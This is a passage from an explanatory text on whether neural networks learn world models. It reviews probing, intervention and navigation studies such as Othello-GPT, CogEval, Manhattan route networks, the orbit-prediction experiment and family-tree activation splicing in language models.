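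Algebra shows why the choice of labels matters. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if the current player is Black and −1 if White. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ. To read the colour, a linear probe needs a weighted sum *am* + *bt* + *k* that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0, which add up to 2*k* > 0. The two white cases require *a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0, which add up to 2*k* < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so a linear probe can read *m* from the activations without being able to read the colour.

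The new labels also made the intervention simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which produced an average of 0.02 errors.

Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence after this, because a linear probe is too weak to work out the board from a list of moves, and because she and some collaborators tried to refute the result and failed. She also accepts that the interventions show that the network uses its representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis (2025)* then tested seven language models on Othello and reported that they learned similar board features.

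Nanda and colleagues partly worked out how the network computes the state of the board from the moves. The first layer collects the moves played so far, which is enough to tell with 98.9 percent accuracy whether a square is empty. Some parts of the network take information from only one player's moves. The network also represents which discs have just changed colour, and subtracting this information from the activations changes the network's predictions.

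A program could update the board after every move, using the previous board and a list of the discs that have just changed colour. This would be a transition *T′* like that of the dial on the ring line. But Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't work this way for a whole game, because each step would need another layer, and it has eight layers while a game can last 60 moves. The network must instead calculate each board from the list of moves in a few parallel steps. An experimenter can still run it forward by adding imaginary moves to the list and reading the resulting board with a probe, but this does not show that the network runs ahead in this way when it predicts a move.

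From about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that shortcuts are enough at this stage, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But changing a disc late in the game changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network may use the board and the shortcuts together.

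### Places and years

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and timelines in Llama 2, a set of general language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran the names of places and of things that have dates through the models and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They then fitted one linear probe for latitude and longitude and another for time.

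If each row of *A* contains the activations for one name and each row of *Y* contains its true coordinates, the probe's weights *W* are the ones that minimise

$$\|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted coordinates. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit accidental patterns in the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the penalty's strength, λ, by leaving names out of the training and checking how well the probe predicted their coordinates.

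*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition (2026)* studies the smallest of these models again with a more flexible method. It uses the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. A linear probe for the year can find only a straight line in the activations along which the years increase. The new method searches for many smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can read. One such function might be high for works of the 1960s and low for all others. Together, these functions show how the activations change from year to year, possibly along a curve.

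These probes provide evidence that the language model contains something like a map, but much less evidence that it worked the map out. People write about nearby cities in similar contexts, so counts of which words occur together already contain some geographic information. Andreas notes that text-analysis methods without neural networks can also recover maps. Showing that the language model uses the coordinates would require an intervention like the one in the Othello experiment.

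Andreas describes interventions on other facts, which show that related facts in a model can be only loosely connected. His group altered a language model's activations for the name Sundar Pichai so that Pichai worked for Apple instead of Google. The model's text then placed him at Apple, although as a vice-president. A question about who runs Google would still get the answer Pichai, because the researchers had not changed the activations for "Google". On the Othello board, by contrast, changing one disc changed which moves were legal on other squares. The group also altered "fork" so that people used it for chopping wood. This made the model more likely to treat a fork as dangerous, which is sensible. It also made the model more likely to give forks properties of trees, which suggests that the change had spread through word associations too.

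A probe's output can also disagree with the model's answer. Andreas reports that probes recovered the truth about the world somewhat better than direct questions to the models did. A model might contain the information that Sting isn't a police officer and still answer that he is. In other cases, the model answered correctly and the probe was unsure. These disagreements make it risky to treat a probe's output as what the network "knows".

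### Maps, orreries and simulators

In a post of July 2024 and a lecture the following month, Andreas ranked models by the questions they can help a user answer. Mitchell, who describes the post, puts a lookup table at the bottom because it contains only answers stored in advance, like the list of journeys on the ring line. A map of the solar system ranks next. From a chart of the planets' distances from the Sun, a user can calculate how much further out Saturn is than Mercury, even if nobody has written the answer down.

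Such a chart can't predict where the planets will be in three weeks. For that, we need an orrery, a mechanical model with planets on geared arms. The user sets it to today's positions and turns a crank until, say, the next eclipse. But its gears fix the orbits, so to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, the user would have to take it apart and build different gears. A gravitational simulator can answer this question because it calculates the orbits from masses, positions and velocities, but it needs much more computing power and a more detailed description of the starting state.

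| Model | A question it can answer | What is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One that somebody has already answered | The answers |
| Map | How far apart are two orbits? | The state |
| Orrery | When is the next eclipse? | The orbits |
| Simulator | What if Earth and Mars changed places? | The laws of physics |

In 2024, Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they simply produce text. He thought they began to rise above that level only when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Mitchell considers a network's representations of geography and timelines map-like, and its record of who is doing what in a story closer to an orrery. In her 2025 essays, she wrote that she knew of little evidence that language models contained detailed causal simulations.

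Craik's tide predictor is an orrery in this sense, since a crank runs it forward and its gears determine what can happen. But the ranking has no separate place for the organism's own possible actions. It is closer to Minsky's definition than to Craik's in that it judges a model by the answers a user can get from it. Andreas stresses that it also takes account of how much work the user has to do. A probe does some of that work, so reading the Othello board with one doesn't show how easily the network could get the same answer.

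### A definition in one diagram

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, a 2025 paper by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, bases a definition of a world model on probing. All three had worked on the Othello study, which Kenneth Li led. The diagram below combines the definition's main conditions.

$$\begin{array}{ccccc}
X & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & Z & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & Y\\
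{\scriptstyle \alpha}\big\uparrow & & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle g} & & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle h}\\
W & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi_1\;} & M & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi_2\;} & A
\end{array}$$

The top row is the network, which turns an input *X* into activations *Z* and then into an output *Y*. The bottom row is a simplified description of the same process. The diagram "commutes" if every route between the same two points gives the same result.

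Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units, later known as the sentiment neuron, showed whether a review was favourable.

| Symbol | Meaning in the review network |
|---|---|
| *W* | The world in which people write reviews, including their feelings |
| α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| *X* | The text of a review |
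| *f*₁, *Z* | The first part of the calculation and the activations it produces |
| *g* | Reading the value of one unit |
| *M* | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | A person's judgement of that sentiment |
| *f*₂, *Y* | The rest of the calculation and the next character |
| *h*, *A* | A person's judgement of the network's text, and the sentiment they find in it |

*M* is a world model in *Z* if the left half of the diagram commutes:

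$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi_1(w)$$

In the example, this means that reading the sentiment neuron after the network processes a review gives the same answer as a person's judgment of how the writer felt. The two answers don't have to match exactly, because Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation.

Without further conditions, this would be too easy to satisfy, for much the same reason that structural likeness was too easy to establish in Newman's argument. We could choose any function *g*, however complicated, and define φ₁ as whatever makes the two sides equal. The definition therefore requires each function to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance. For *g*, the class might be linear functions or, as here, functions that read a single unit. For φ₁, which starts from the world itself, it might be judgements that a person can make quickly, though Li, Viégas and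 Wattenberg admit that this class is vague.

### Learned, emergent and causal

The remaining conditions rule out simple readings that succeed for uninteresting reasons. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input *X*. The sentiment neuron in the review network passes this test, because an equally simple function would read a single character of the review, which can't tell us whether the writer was satisfied. The test would be harder if *g* could be any linear function, because the comparison would then include a weighted count of words such as "excellent" and "refund", which often reveals the sentiment by itself. Whether a model counts as learned therefore depends on which functions count as simple.

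This condition also affects the evidence about places and years. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think Gurnee and Tegmark's result needs more work to show that the model is learned, because simple word counts already contain some geographic information.

They also give a mathematical example, which the harbour from Craik's chapter can illustrate. We cannot work out the positions of the tide predictor's two wheels from the height of the water at one moment. But if we know the wheels' periods, four successive hourly heights are in principle enough to calculate both positions with weighted sums. Suppose a network learns to predict the tide from a long series of heights, and a linear probe finds the two wheels' positions in its activations. The input already contained this information in an equally simple form, so the probe's result would not by itself show that the network had discovered anything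 about the moon and the sun.

A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output *Y*. The term does not refer to sudden appearance during training. The sentiment neuron meets this definition because the review network outputs only a prediction of the next character, which doesn't reveal the sentiment. If engineers had trained the network to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the sentiment could be read from the output, so finding it inside the network would be unsurprising.

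Finally, a world model is *causal* if the right half of the diagram also commutes:

$$\varphi_2(g(z))=h(f_2(z))$$

Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron while the network wrote. People judged the text to be negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The value of the model therefore predicts one aspect of the output, but not the next character. Predicting the next character would require φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model that satisfies this stricter equation causally complete. They think researchers might find one in a network that does a simple arithmetic task, but probably never in a chatbot.

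They think most models in a chatbot are probably local, meaning that the diagram commutes only for some states of the world. The model of the beakers is an example. There is no evidence that it explains anything about how the same network responds to text on other subjects.

### Craik without simulation

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite Craik as suggesting that the mind builds small-scale models "to anticipate events". They also mention place cells and grid cells, which they regard as implementing such models in rats. They describe the common element of these ideas as a function from neural activity to some aspect of the real world. This description omits anticipation, and their definition does not require "any kind of ability to simulate the results of actions".

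The condition on structure is also weaker than the equation φ(T(w)) = T′(φ(w)), because neither *T* nor *T′* appears in the diagram. The sentiment neuron therefore satisfies the definition, but like the station label, it would not be a model in Craik's sense, because it contains no process that could show how the writer's feelings will change.

The definition can also exclude systems that Craik might have accepted. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that the networks in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) do not necessarily contain a world model under their 2025 definition. Ha and Schmidhuber call a network a world model because of what it predicts, and their predictor clearly simulates the game. But it contains a world model in the 2025 sense only if a simple function can read a simple description of the game from its activations.

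For the same reason, perfect predictions aren't enough. A programmer could write a table that lists every possible series of moves in noughts and crosses with the resulting board. The table would never make a mistake, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

### A bag of local rules?

In mid-2024, student researchers in a training programme run with Nanda studied how Othello-GPT calculates the board. According to Mitchell, they found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than one general procedure. One unit applied the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the same player. This is right if the move trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. If the move trapped discs in another direction instead, other rules would have to outweigh this one.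 Another unit treated B4 as empty if it had not been played before A4, which is wrong if a player moves to B4 later.

The students conjectured that the network combines many such rules, which are individually unreliable and sometimes contradict one another. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well by adding circles to circles. She thinks the network's representation of the Othello board is causal and relevant to its task, but she doubts that it is the kind of abstract model that people could adapt to a new situation, such as a 10-by-10 board. She concludes that there is no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in large language models, though there is some in networks trained on narrow subjects such as games and mazes.

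The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* uses the same findings to argue that networks can predict sequences very well without learning a model of the world that produces them. Marcus complains more broadly that language models have no explicit world model.

Defenders of world models can answer that these rules explain how the network gets the board, but not what it does with it. In the 2025 diagram, the rules belong to *f*₁ and the interventions test *f*₂. Even if many unreliable rules produce the network's internal board, it can still represent the real one, provided that their combined result is nearly always right. When Li, Hopkins and colleagues created internal boards that can't occur in a game, the network's predictions matched those boards almost perfectly. This is difficult to explain if its choice of moves depended only on familiar games.

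Local rules may also suit both the game and the network. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines through one square, so a person would check it locally too. And an eight-layer network can't replay a 60-move game one move at a time, so it can't use the short general procedure that a programmer would write. These points make the rules less surprising, but they don't resolve Mitchell's concern about new situations, because a network whose rules refer to A4 and B4 individually has no rule for a square that its training never included.

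Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that if their diagram commutes only approximately, the world model explains part of the network's behaviour, and unreliable rules may explain the rest. They think this is probably true of many networks, including Othello-GPT. Mitchell suspects that people also combine abstract models with rules of thumb.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models (2025)* takes a firmer position, arguing that studies of networks' internal calculations make the sceptical view increasingly hard to defend. It describes that view as treating a language model as an approximation of "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it has memorised an enormous table of replies. The Othello experiments are evidence against a simple table, since the network could handle the quarter of all games that it had never seen, but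 they are weaker evidence against a large collection of overlapping rules, which can also cover unseen games.

Studies outside board games leave the same two possibilities open. Andreas mentions a study by Jin and Rinard that found activations corresponding to the state of a program's execution in networks trained on computer programs. MIT News announced the discovery of "simulations of reality" inside language models. By contrast, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues in which ordinary networks made accurate predictions without capturing the physical law behind them.

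Mitchell suggests that people form abstract models partly because their memory, speed and energy are limited, whereas a large network can store an enormous number of special rules. If she is right, limiting a network might push it towards a more general model. Liu and colleagues investigate a related approach, building a few general assumptions into the network to guide what it learns, but not the physical law itself.

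## Shortcut, detour and relational tests of trained networks, 2023 to 2026

Changing a disc in Othello-GPT's internal record of the board shows that the network uses that record, but not how it would perform in an unfamiliar situation, which was Mitchell's concern. Tolman had the same difficulty with rats, because a rat can run a practised maze as well with a strip map of a single path as with a comprehensive map. He therefore blocked old paths and opened new ones to find out which kind the rat had. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have run similar tests on neural networks.

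### Six rooms and two chests

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), turned experiments on human planning into written puzzles for language models. They thought the puzzles were unlikely to be in the models' training data, because the original participants had watched videos or stepped through pictures.

The simplest puzzle has a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars. The model must choose the room that leads to the most money, and then choose again after one of these changes:

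| Test | What changes | Best choice from the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Room 2 |
| New connections | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | Room 1 |
| New reward | The chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars | Room 1 |
| Shortcut | A new room 7 leads straight to room 6 | Room 7 |
| Detour | The old door to room 6 no longer opens, but new rooms 7 and 8 lead there | Room 7 |

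A model that has stored only "room 2 is best" fails all four changed versions. To handle the new connections, a model has to join the start of one journey to the end of the other, as the driver on the ring line did when a link closed.

The researchers tested GPT-4 and several weaker models on six layouts of rooms, people or objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It scored 0.56 on shortcuts and 0.55 on detours. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, its shortcut score rose to 1.00, but its score on a version of the shortcut task with a teleporting portal stayed at about 0.5.

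The worst failures came in layouts with dense clusters of rooms. GPT-4 could list which rooms were connected, but when it had to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away, it failed in all 30 runs at its least random setting and succeeded in at most 10 percent of runs at each of the other settings. It took needlessly long routes and went in circles, and more than a fifth of its four-step plans used a connection that did not exist.

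Size alone does not explain these failures, because the models did worse on a tree of seven rooms than on parallel lines of twelve. Momennejad and colleagues point out that in the simple layouts, the prompt spells out each complete route, so a model needs to alter only one step. In the clustered layouts, the prompt gives the connections and the model has to build the route. They conclude that the models retrieved routes and had little or no ability to plan with a cognitive map. But these prompts describe the maze, which a rat would have to discover. A model that lists the connections correctly and then fails to find a route has the information for a map but does not use it. The researchers also had no human scores on the written puzzles for comparison.

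### Language models after GPT-4

*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models recognise when a walk returns to an earlier place. For example, someone finds an apple, moves up to a banana, right to an orange and down to a grape, then moves left, and the model must say what they find. The answer is the apple, although the text never states that the last step leads back to it. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine had learned from many layouts that such moves return to the start. On square grids, GPT-4 answered 71 percent of these questions correctly after eight steps, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. On hexagonal grids it did worse than guessing. Yamada and colleagues suggest that tables and city grids in the training text made squares easier. If so, GPT-4 had learned much more about one common kind of layout than about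 space in general.

In 2025, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* answered "Not yet" and reported that the leading models of the time performed near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. Models that reason in writing before they answer had begun to do better on some tasks. Nasir (2024) reported in *GameTraversalBenchmark* that OpenAI's o1, one of the first such models, scored 67.84 percent on a test of crossing two-dimensional game maps.

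*How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) tested models trained to write out a map before planning. These models could plan on larger grids than those in their training, while models trained to reason in the usual way could not. Examples in the prompt did not produce the same ability in any of the general-purpose models tested.

In benchmarks from 2026, models must build the map themselves. In *Theory of Space* (2026), a model explores a set of rooms and reports its map after every move. GPT-5.2 often turned until it detected a doorway and then headed for it, while other models more often repeated earlier checks. GPT-5.2's maps were noticeably better when it received descriptions of the rooms rather than pictures. *Mind over Space* (2026) gives models a video filmed by someone moving through a building, asks for a map and a route, and runs the route in a simulator.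 It reports that standard training does not produce this ability, that the main obstacle is spatial reasoning rather than perception, and that plans get worse as routes get longer. Special training on maps and landmarks improved the results.

These tasks differ too much from CogEval's puzzles to show how far models have advanced since GPT-4. However, models had trouble with long routes in 2023 and still did in early 2026.

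### Learning Manhattan from directions

A network that learns only from routes is closer to Tolman's rats, because nobody describes the layout to it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained such networks on directions through Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave the start and the destination, followed by a list of compass directions such as "east" and "north".

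One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. Each then gave directions between new pairs of points, and 96 to 99 percent of its routes were possible. The first network found the shortest path 97 percent of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the networks' activations in more than 90 percent of cases.

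Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it contains no information about the board. A test must check more than the next move to detect such a program.

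### Same place, different place

Their two measures depend on which series of moves a network allows after a given history. The ring line with the East–South link closed is a small example. Its stations now form a line from South through West and North to East, and a clockwise train visits them in that order.

A train can go either way from both West and North, so a single move doesn't distinguish the two stations. Two clockwise moves do, because they lead from West through North to East, but the second is impossible from North. The same is true if the train first goes one stop in either direction and comes back before making those two moves. These are the only three series of up to four moves that are possible from West but not from North, excluding any that merely add moves to a shorter series that already distinguishes the stations. If a network allows two of the three from West and none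 from North, it captures two-thirds of the differences. This share is the recall part of the *distinction* measure. The other part, precision, is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

The *compression* measure uses histories that end in the same place. Suppose two trains start at North, and one goes to East and returns while the other goes to West and returns. Both are back at North, so the same continuations are open to them. The pair of histories scores 1 if the network allows the same continuations after both, and 0 if it allows any continuation after the first history but not the second.

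In terms of the map φ, the compression test checks whether the network gives one place a single state, and the distinction test checks whether it gives two places different states. The dial passed both tests until the link closed. A complete list of past journeys never returns to an earlier state, so it passes the compression test only if its rule for continuing a journey ignores how the train arrived.

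The researchers also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with another legal turn, and the network then had to find its way from the new position.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% chance per turn | Valid routes, 10% chance per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
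| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

*Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, MIT's popular account of this experiment, differs slightly from the paper. In it, Vafa says that closing "just 1 percent of the possible streets" reduced accuracy to 67 percent. In the paper, the streets stay open, and the 1 percent is the chance of a forced detour at each turn. The article also reports that detours made all the navigation networks fail, but in the paper the network trained on random walks was hardly affected.

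The fall to 69 percent seems to mean that the network succeeded on routes without detours and failed on almost all the others. The shortest-path training set has 2.9 million routes and about 120 million items, or about 38 turns per route on average after subtracting the start, the destination and the end marker. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, the chance that a 38-turn route has none is 0.99³⁸, or about 68 percent.

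This looks like a strip map, and the difference between the networks recalls Tolman's claim that too much practice on one path narrows a map. Vafa and colleagues don't make this comparison, but they report the same pattern in the two Othello networks of Li, Hopkins and colleagues. The network trained on random games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as moves were forced. Championship games contain few bad positions and shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so a network trained only on either gets little experience of recovery.

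### A bad driver or a bad map?

Vafa and colleagues also rebuilt the street map that each network's directions implied. They placed the intersections in their true positions, collected routes for 6,400 pairs of points and added a false street only when a route did not fit the real streets. The map from the random-walk network contained some streets labelled "northwest" that ran east and others that could exist only as flyovers.

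A defender of world models can object that errors like these show that a network is weak, not that it lacks a map. People who learned the hedge maze with wormholes also headed in directions that fit no flat map, yet Warren and colleagues still concluded that they had learned a graph of the maze. A network whose routes usually reach their destination may have learned something similar.

As a control, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, as often as the random-walk network made mistakes. The map rebuilt from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the map rebuilt from the network's routes. So the network's errors are not random deviations from an accurate map.

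This control does not rule out a map that is right in most places and wrong in a few, because such a map would also produce errors that aren't random. The random-walk network is the best candidate for having one, since it completed all its test routes even when the researchers overruled about one turn in ten. The compression test is also strict. It counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1 percent, so a pair of histories fails if the same turn gets 1.1 percent after one and 0.9 percent after the other. A half-failed compression test therefore seems compatible with a usable but imperfect map.

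The objection is less convincing for the networks trained on shortest paths. Their training had not included recovering from detours, so poor planning could explain some of their failures on detours. But poor planning does not explain why, in at least 90 percent of pairs of routes ending at the same intersection, the networks allowed different continuations after each route. This happened even though a probe could read the intersection from their activations.

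Better tests can separate a network's map from its ability to plan. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) trains small networks on four-by-four grids of points, then tests some of them on a five-by-five grid. A straight route across the larger grid takes four moves in the same direction, more than fit on a training grid, but its total length does not exceed that of the routes used in training. A separate test requires routes of seven or eight moves, longer than any in training. A network that passed the straight-route test but failed the long-route test would have a usable map and a limited ability to plan.

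A network can also learn where places are without learning the roads between them. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places in an imaginary city 100 kilometres wide. A probe could locate places outside its own training set to within about 1.2 kilometres on average. The researchers next trained the model on shortest routes that left out 200 places. Between these places, the model's routes started and ended roughly where they should, but none exactly matched the shortest path. When the 200 places did appear in training, but never as the start and end of the same route, the model found the exact shortest path for 84 percent of pairs. Its navigation was still fragile when the researchers forced it off its route.

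### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that has learned one task uses the same world model to learn another. They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, but it took Isaac Newton's laws to explain them and to solve other problems. The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, to test whether it had learned Newton's laws.

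Newton's law makes this force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law behind them in five sets of solar systems, and found a different law in each. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When a comparison program received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

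The comparison is a little unfair to the network. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another, and a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The positions therefore contain very little information about that mass, and even Newton could not have worked out the full force from them. He would still have found that the force weakens with the square of the distance, whereas three of the network's five laws don't include distance.

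In Andreas's terms, this network is more like an orrery than a gravitational simulator. It can be run forward to predict the planets' positions, but it does not represent the forces that move them in a way that helps answer a new question.

The same paper tests networks on Othello and on a line of up to five positions, which is much like the ring line with its closed link. The researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled histories and see how it labels the rest. A network that sorts histories by state should give the same label to all histories that end in the same state. Networks of several designs did this fairly well on very short lines, less well on longer ones and worst on Othello. One network trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, no better than an untrained network's 0.71. It scored 0.62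 for telling different boards apart, below the untrained network's 0.84.

The trained networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. When one was trained to report the whole board, it often reported a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This need not conflict with the flipped-disc experiments, which showed that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose its moves. A network can rely on such a board for its original task and make little use of it when learning another. But Craik valued models because they help an organism handle situations it has not met, and these networks do poorly by that standard.

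### Splicing two family trees

None of these experiments shows how a network stores the links between places or people. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) investigated this by combining activations from different prompts. They cite Craik's 1943 book and Tolman's 1948 paper as sources of the idea that animals build internal representations of this kind.

They tested 11 publicly downloadable models with about 600 million to 70 billion weights. Each prompt gave two relationships among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a stated or implied relationship. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. Models with more than about 10 billion weights could usually infer the unstated relationships without examples or extra training. They did as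 well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so their answers did not depend on training data about particular people.

Qin and colleagues recorded the model's activations at each word of the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol, and of a second prompt in which Daisy has a daughter Eve, and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve", and asked the model who Eve's mother was.

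If the model attaches each relationship to a name, Eve's activations should carry the label "daughter of Daisy", and the answer should be Daisy. If it stores the family's structure separately, Eve should take Beth's place in the first family, and the answer should be Alice. The models answered as if Eve's mother were Alice. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter.

These further answers rule out two simpler explanations. If a model stored only the order of the words, the spliced prompt would amount to "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", which does not connect Eve to Carol. The connection would also be lost if the model stored two separate mother–daughter pairs joined only by the name "Beth". The model must represent that the daughter in the first pair is also the mother in the second, whatever her name is. The same pattern appeared in every setting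 for every model that could do the task.

### Names plus roles

Qin and colleagues next tested whether a model simply adds the name to the role. If *a*(*n*, *s*) is the set of activations for name *n* in role *s*, their hypothesis is

$$a(n,s)\approx\phi_{\text{name}}(n)+\phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, found by adding a name's contribution to a role's. Alice's name contributes (3, 1) and Beth's (1, 2), while the role of grandmother contributes (0, 4) and the role of mother (2, 0). Alice as grandmother is then (3, 5), and Beth as mother is (3, 2). A third name, Grace, contributes (5, 5), which makes (5, 9) as grandmother and (7, 5) as mother. Subtracting Grace's grandmother activation from her mother activation cancels her name's contribution and leaves the change of role, (2, −4).

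Adding this change to Alice's activations gives (5, 1), which exactly matches Alice as mother. Subtracting it from Beth's gives (1, 6), which matches Beth as grandmother. The two women have exchanged roles, although the change came from somebody else. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but when the researchers made the same kind of swap in them, the models answered as if the two people had changed places in most of the settings and models tested.

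Whittington and colleagues built a similar separation into the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, whereas the language models acquired theirs by learning to predict text.

### Links that wait for a question

A model could compute Carol's place in the family as soon as her name appears, or it could store only the links from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol and combine them when asked about Alice and Carol. The first method resembles the way the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine updates its position at every step.

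To find out which method the models use, Qin and colleagues took two prompts that differ only in their first relationship:

| Prompt | First link | Second link | Carol's relation to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | Granddaughter |
| Donor | Alice has mother Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | Sister |

The researchers copied the activations for the second link, including Carol's name, from the donor prompt into the original. The model should then treat Carol as Alice's sister if her activations contained her place in the whole family, and as Alice's granddaughter if they contained only her link to Beth. The models mostly treated her as the granddaughter, and the results were similar in the other settings. In some cases, mainly with family trees, the answers moved towards the donor's and occasionally matched them, but the researchers don't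 know why. So the models store mostly pairwise links, but sometimes also work out part of the larger structure in advance.

If a model stores links and joins them only when asked, each extra link adds work when it answers. This may help explain why GPT-4 could list the connections in CogEval's clustered layouts but not find a path through them. It is only a possible explanation, because nobody has examined GPT-4's activations on those puzzles.

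### A false memory of Daisy

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model has to get from Beth's name to her role, from her role to her mother's role, and from her mother's role to her mother's name. Qin and colleagues found that the models use separate stored associations for the steps from name to role and from role to name. They narrowed each kind down to a small number spread over many layers.

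They then changed only the associations that lead from Alice's role to her name, so that these led to "Daisy". A model edited this way still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, because that question starts from Alice's name and ends at Beth's. But it answered that Beth's mother was Daisy. Both answers fit a single family tree only if Beth has two mothers.

The contradiction shows that nothing in the model restored consistency after the artificial change. Because that change caused the contradiction, the result is not evidence that models normally hold contradictory beliefs about families. Andreas's group saw something similar when they changed a model to place Sundar Pichai at Apple and it still named him as the head of Google.

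Qin and colleagues compare their findings with a symbol-processing machine and with the hippocampus, but not with Tolman's strip and comprehensive maps or Johnson-Laird's mental models. A strip map would hold only the relationships given in the prompt, in the order given. The models can combine links and answer questions in either direction, so within a family of three they have more than a strip map. But their links are closer to the labelled graph that Warren and colleagues proposed than to the kind of comprehensive map that O'Keefe and Nadel proposed, in which every place has a position relative to all the others.

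In Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, a listener puts Alice, Beth and Carol into one arrangement and reads the unstated relationship from it. Replacing Alice with Daisy in that arrangement would change the answers to both questions at once, just as a single peg blocked the dial from either side. A model that joins stored links when asked contrasts more sharply with this integrated mental model. It works more like the mental logic that Johnson-Laird opposed, in which people derive new relationships from the premises.

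With only three people and two links, though, building a larger arrangement helps a model little. The experimenters also read the answer directly after the question, before the model could reason in writing. Qin and colleagues suggest that written reasoning could change the map itself, because a model can use the activations for its own intermediate steps just as it uses those for the prompt.

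## Do networks try out alternatives internally? Evidence from 2024 to 2026

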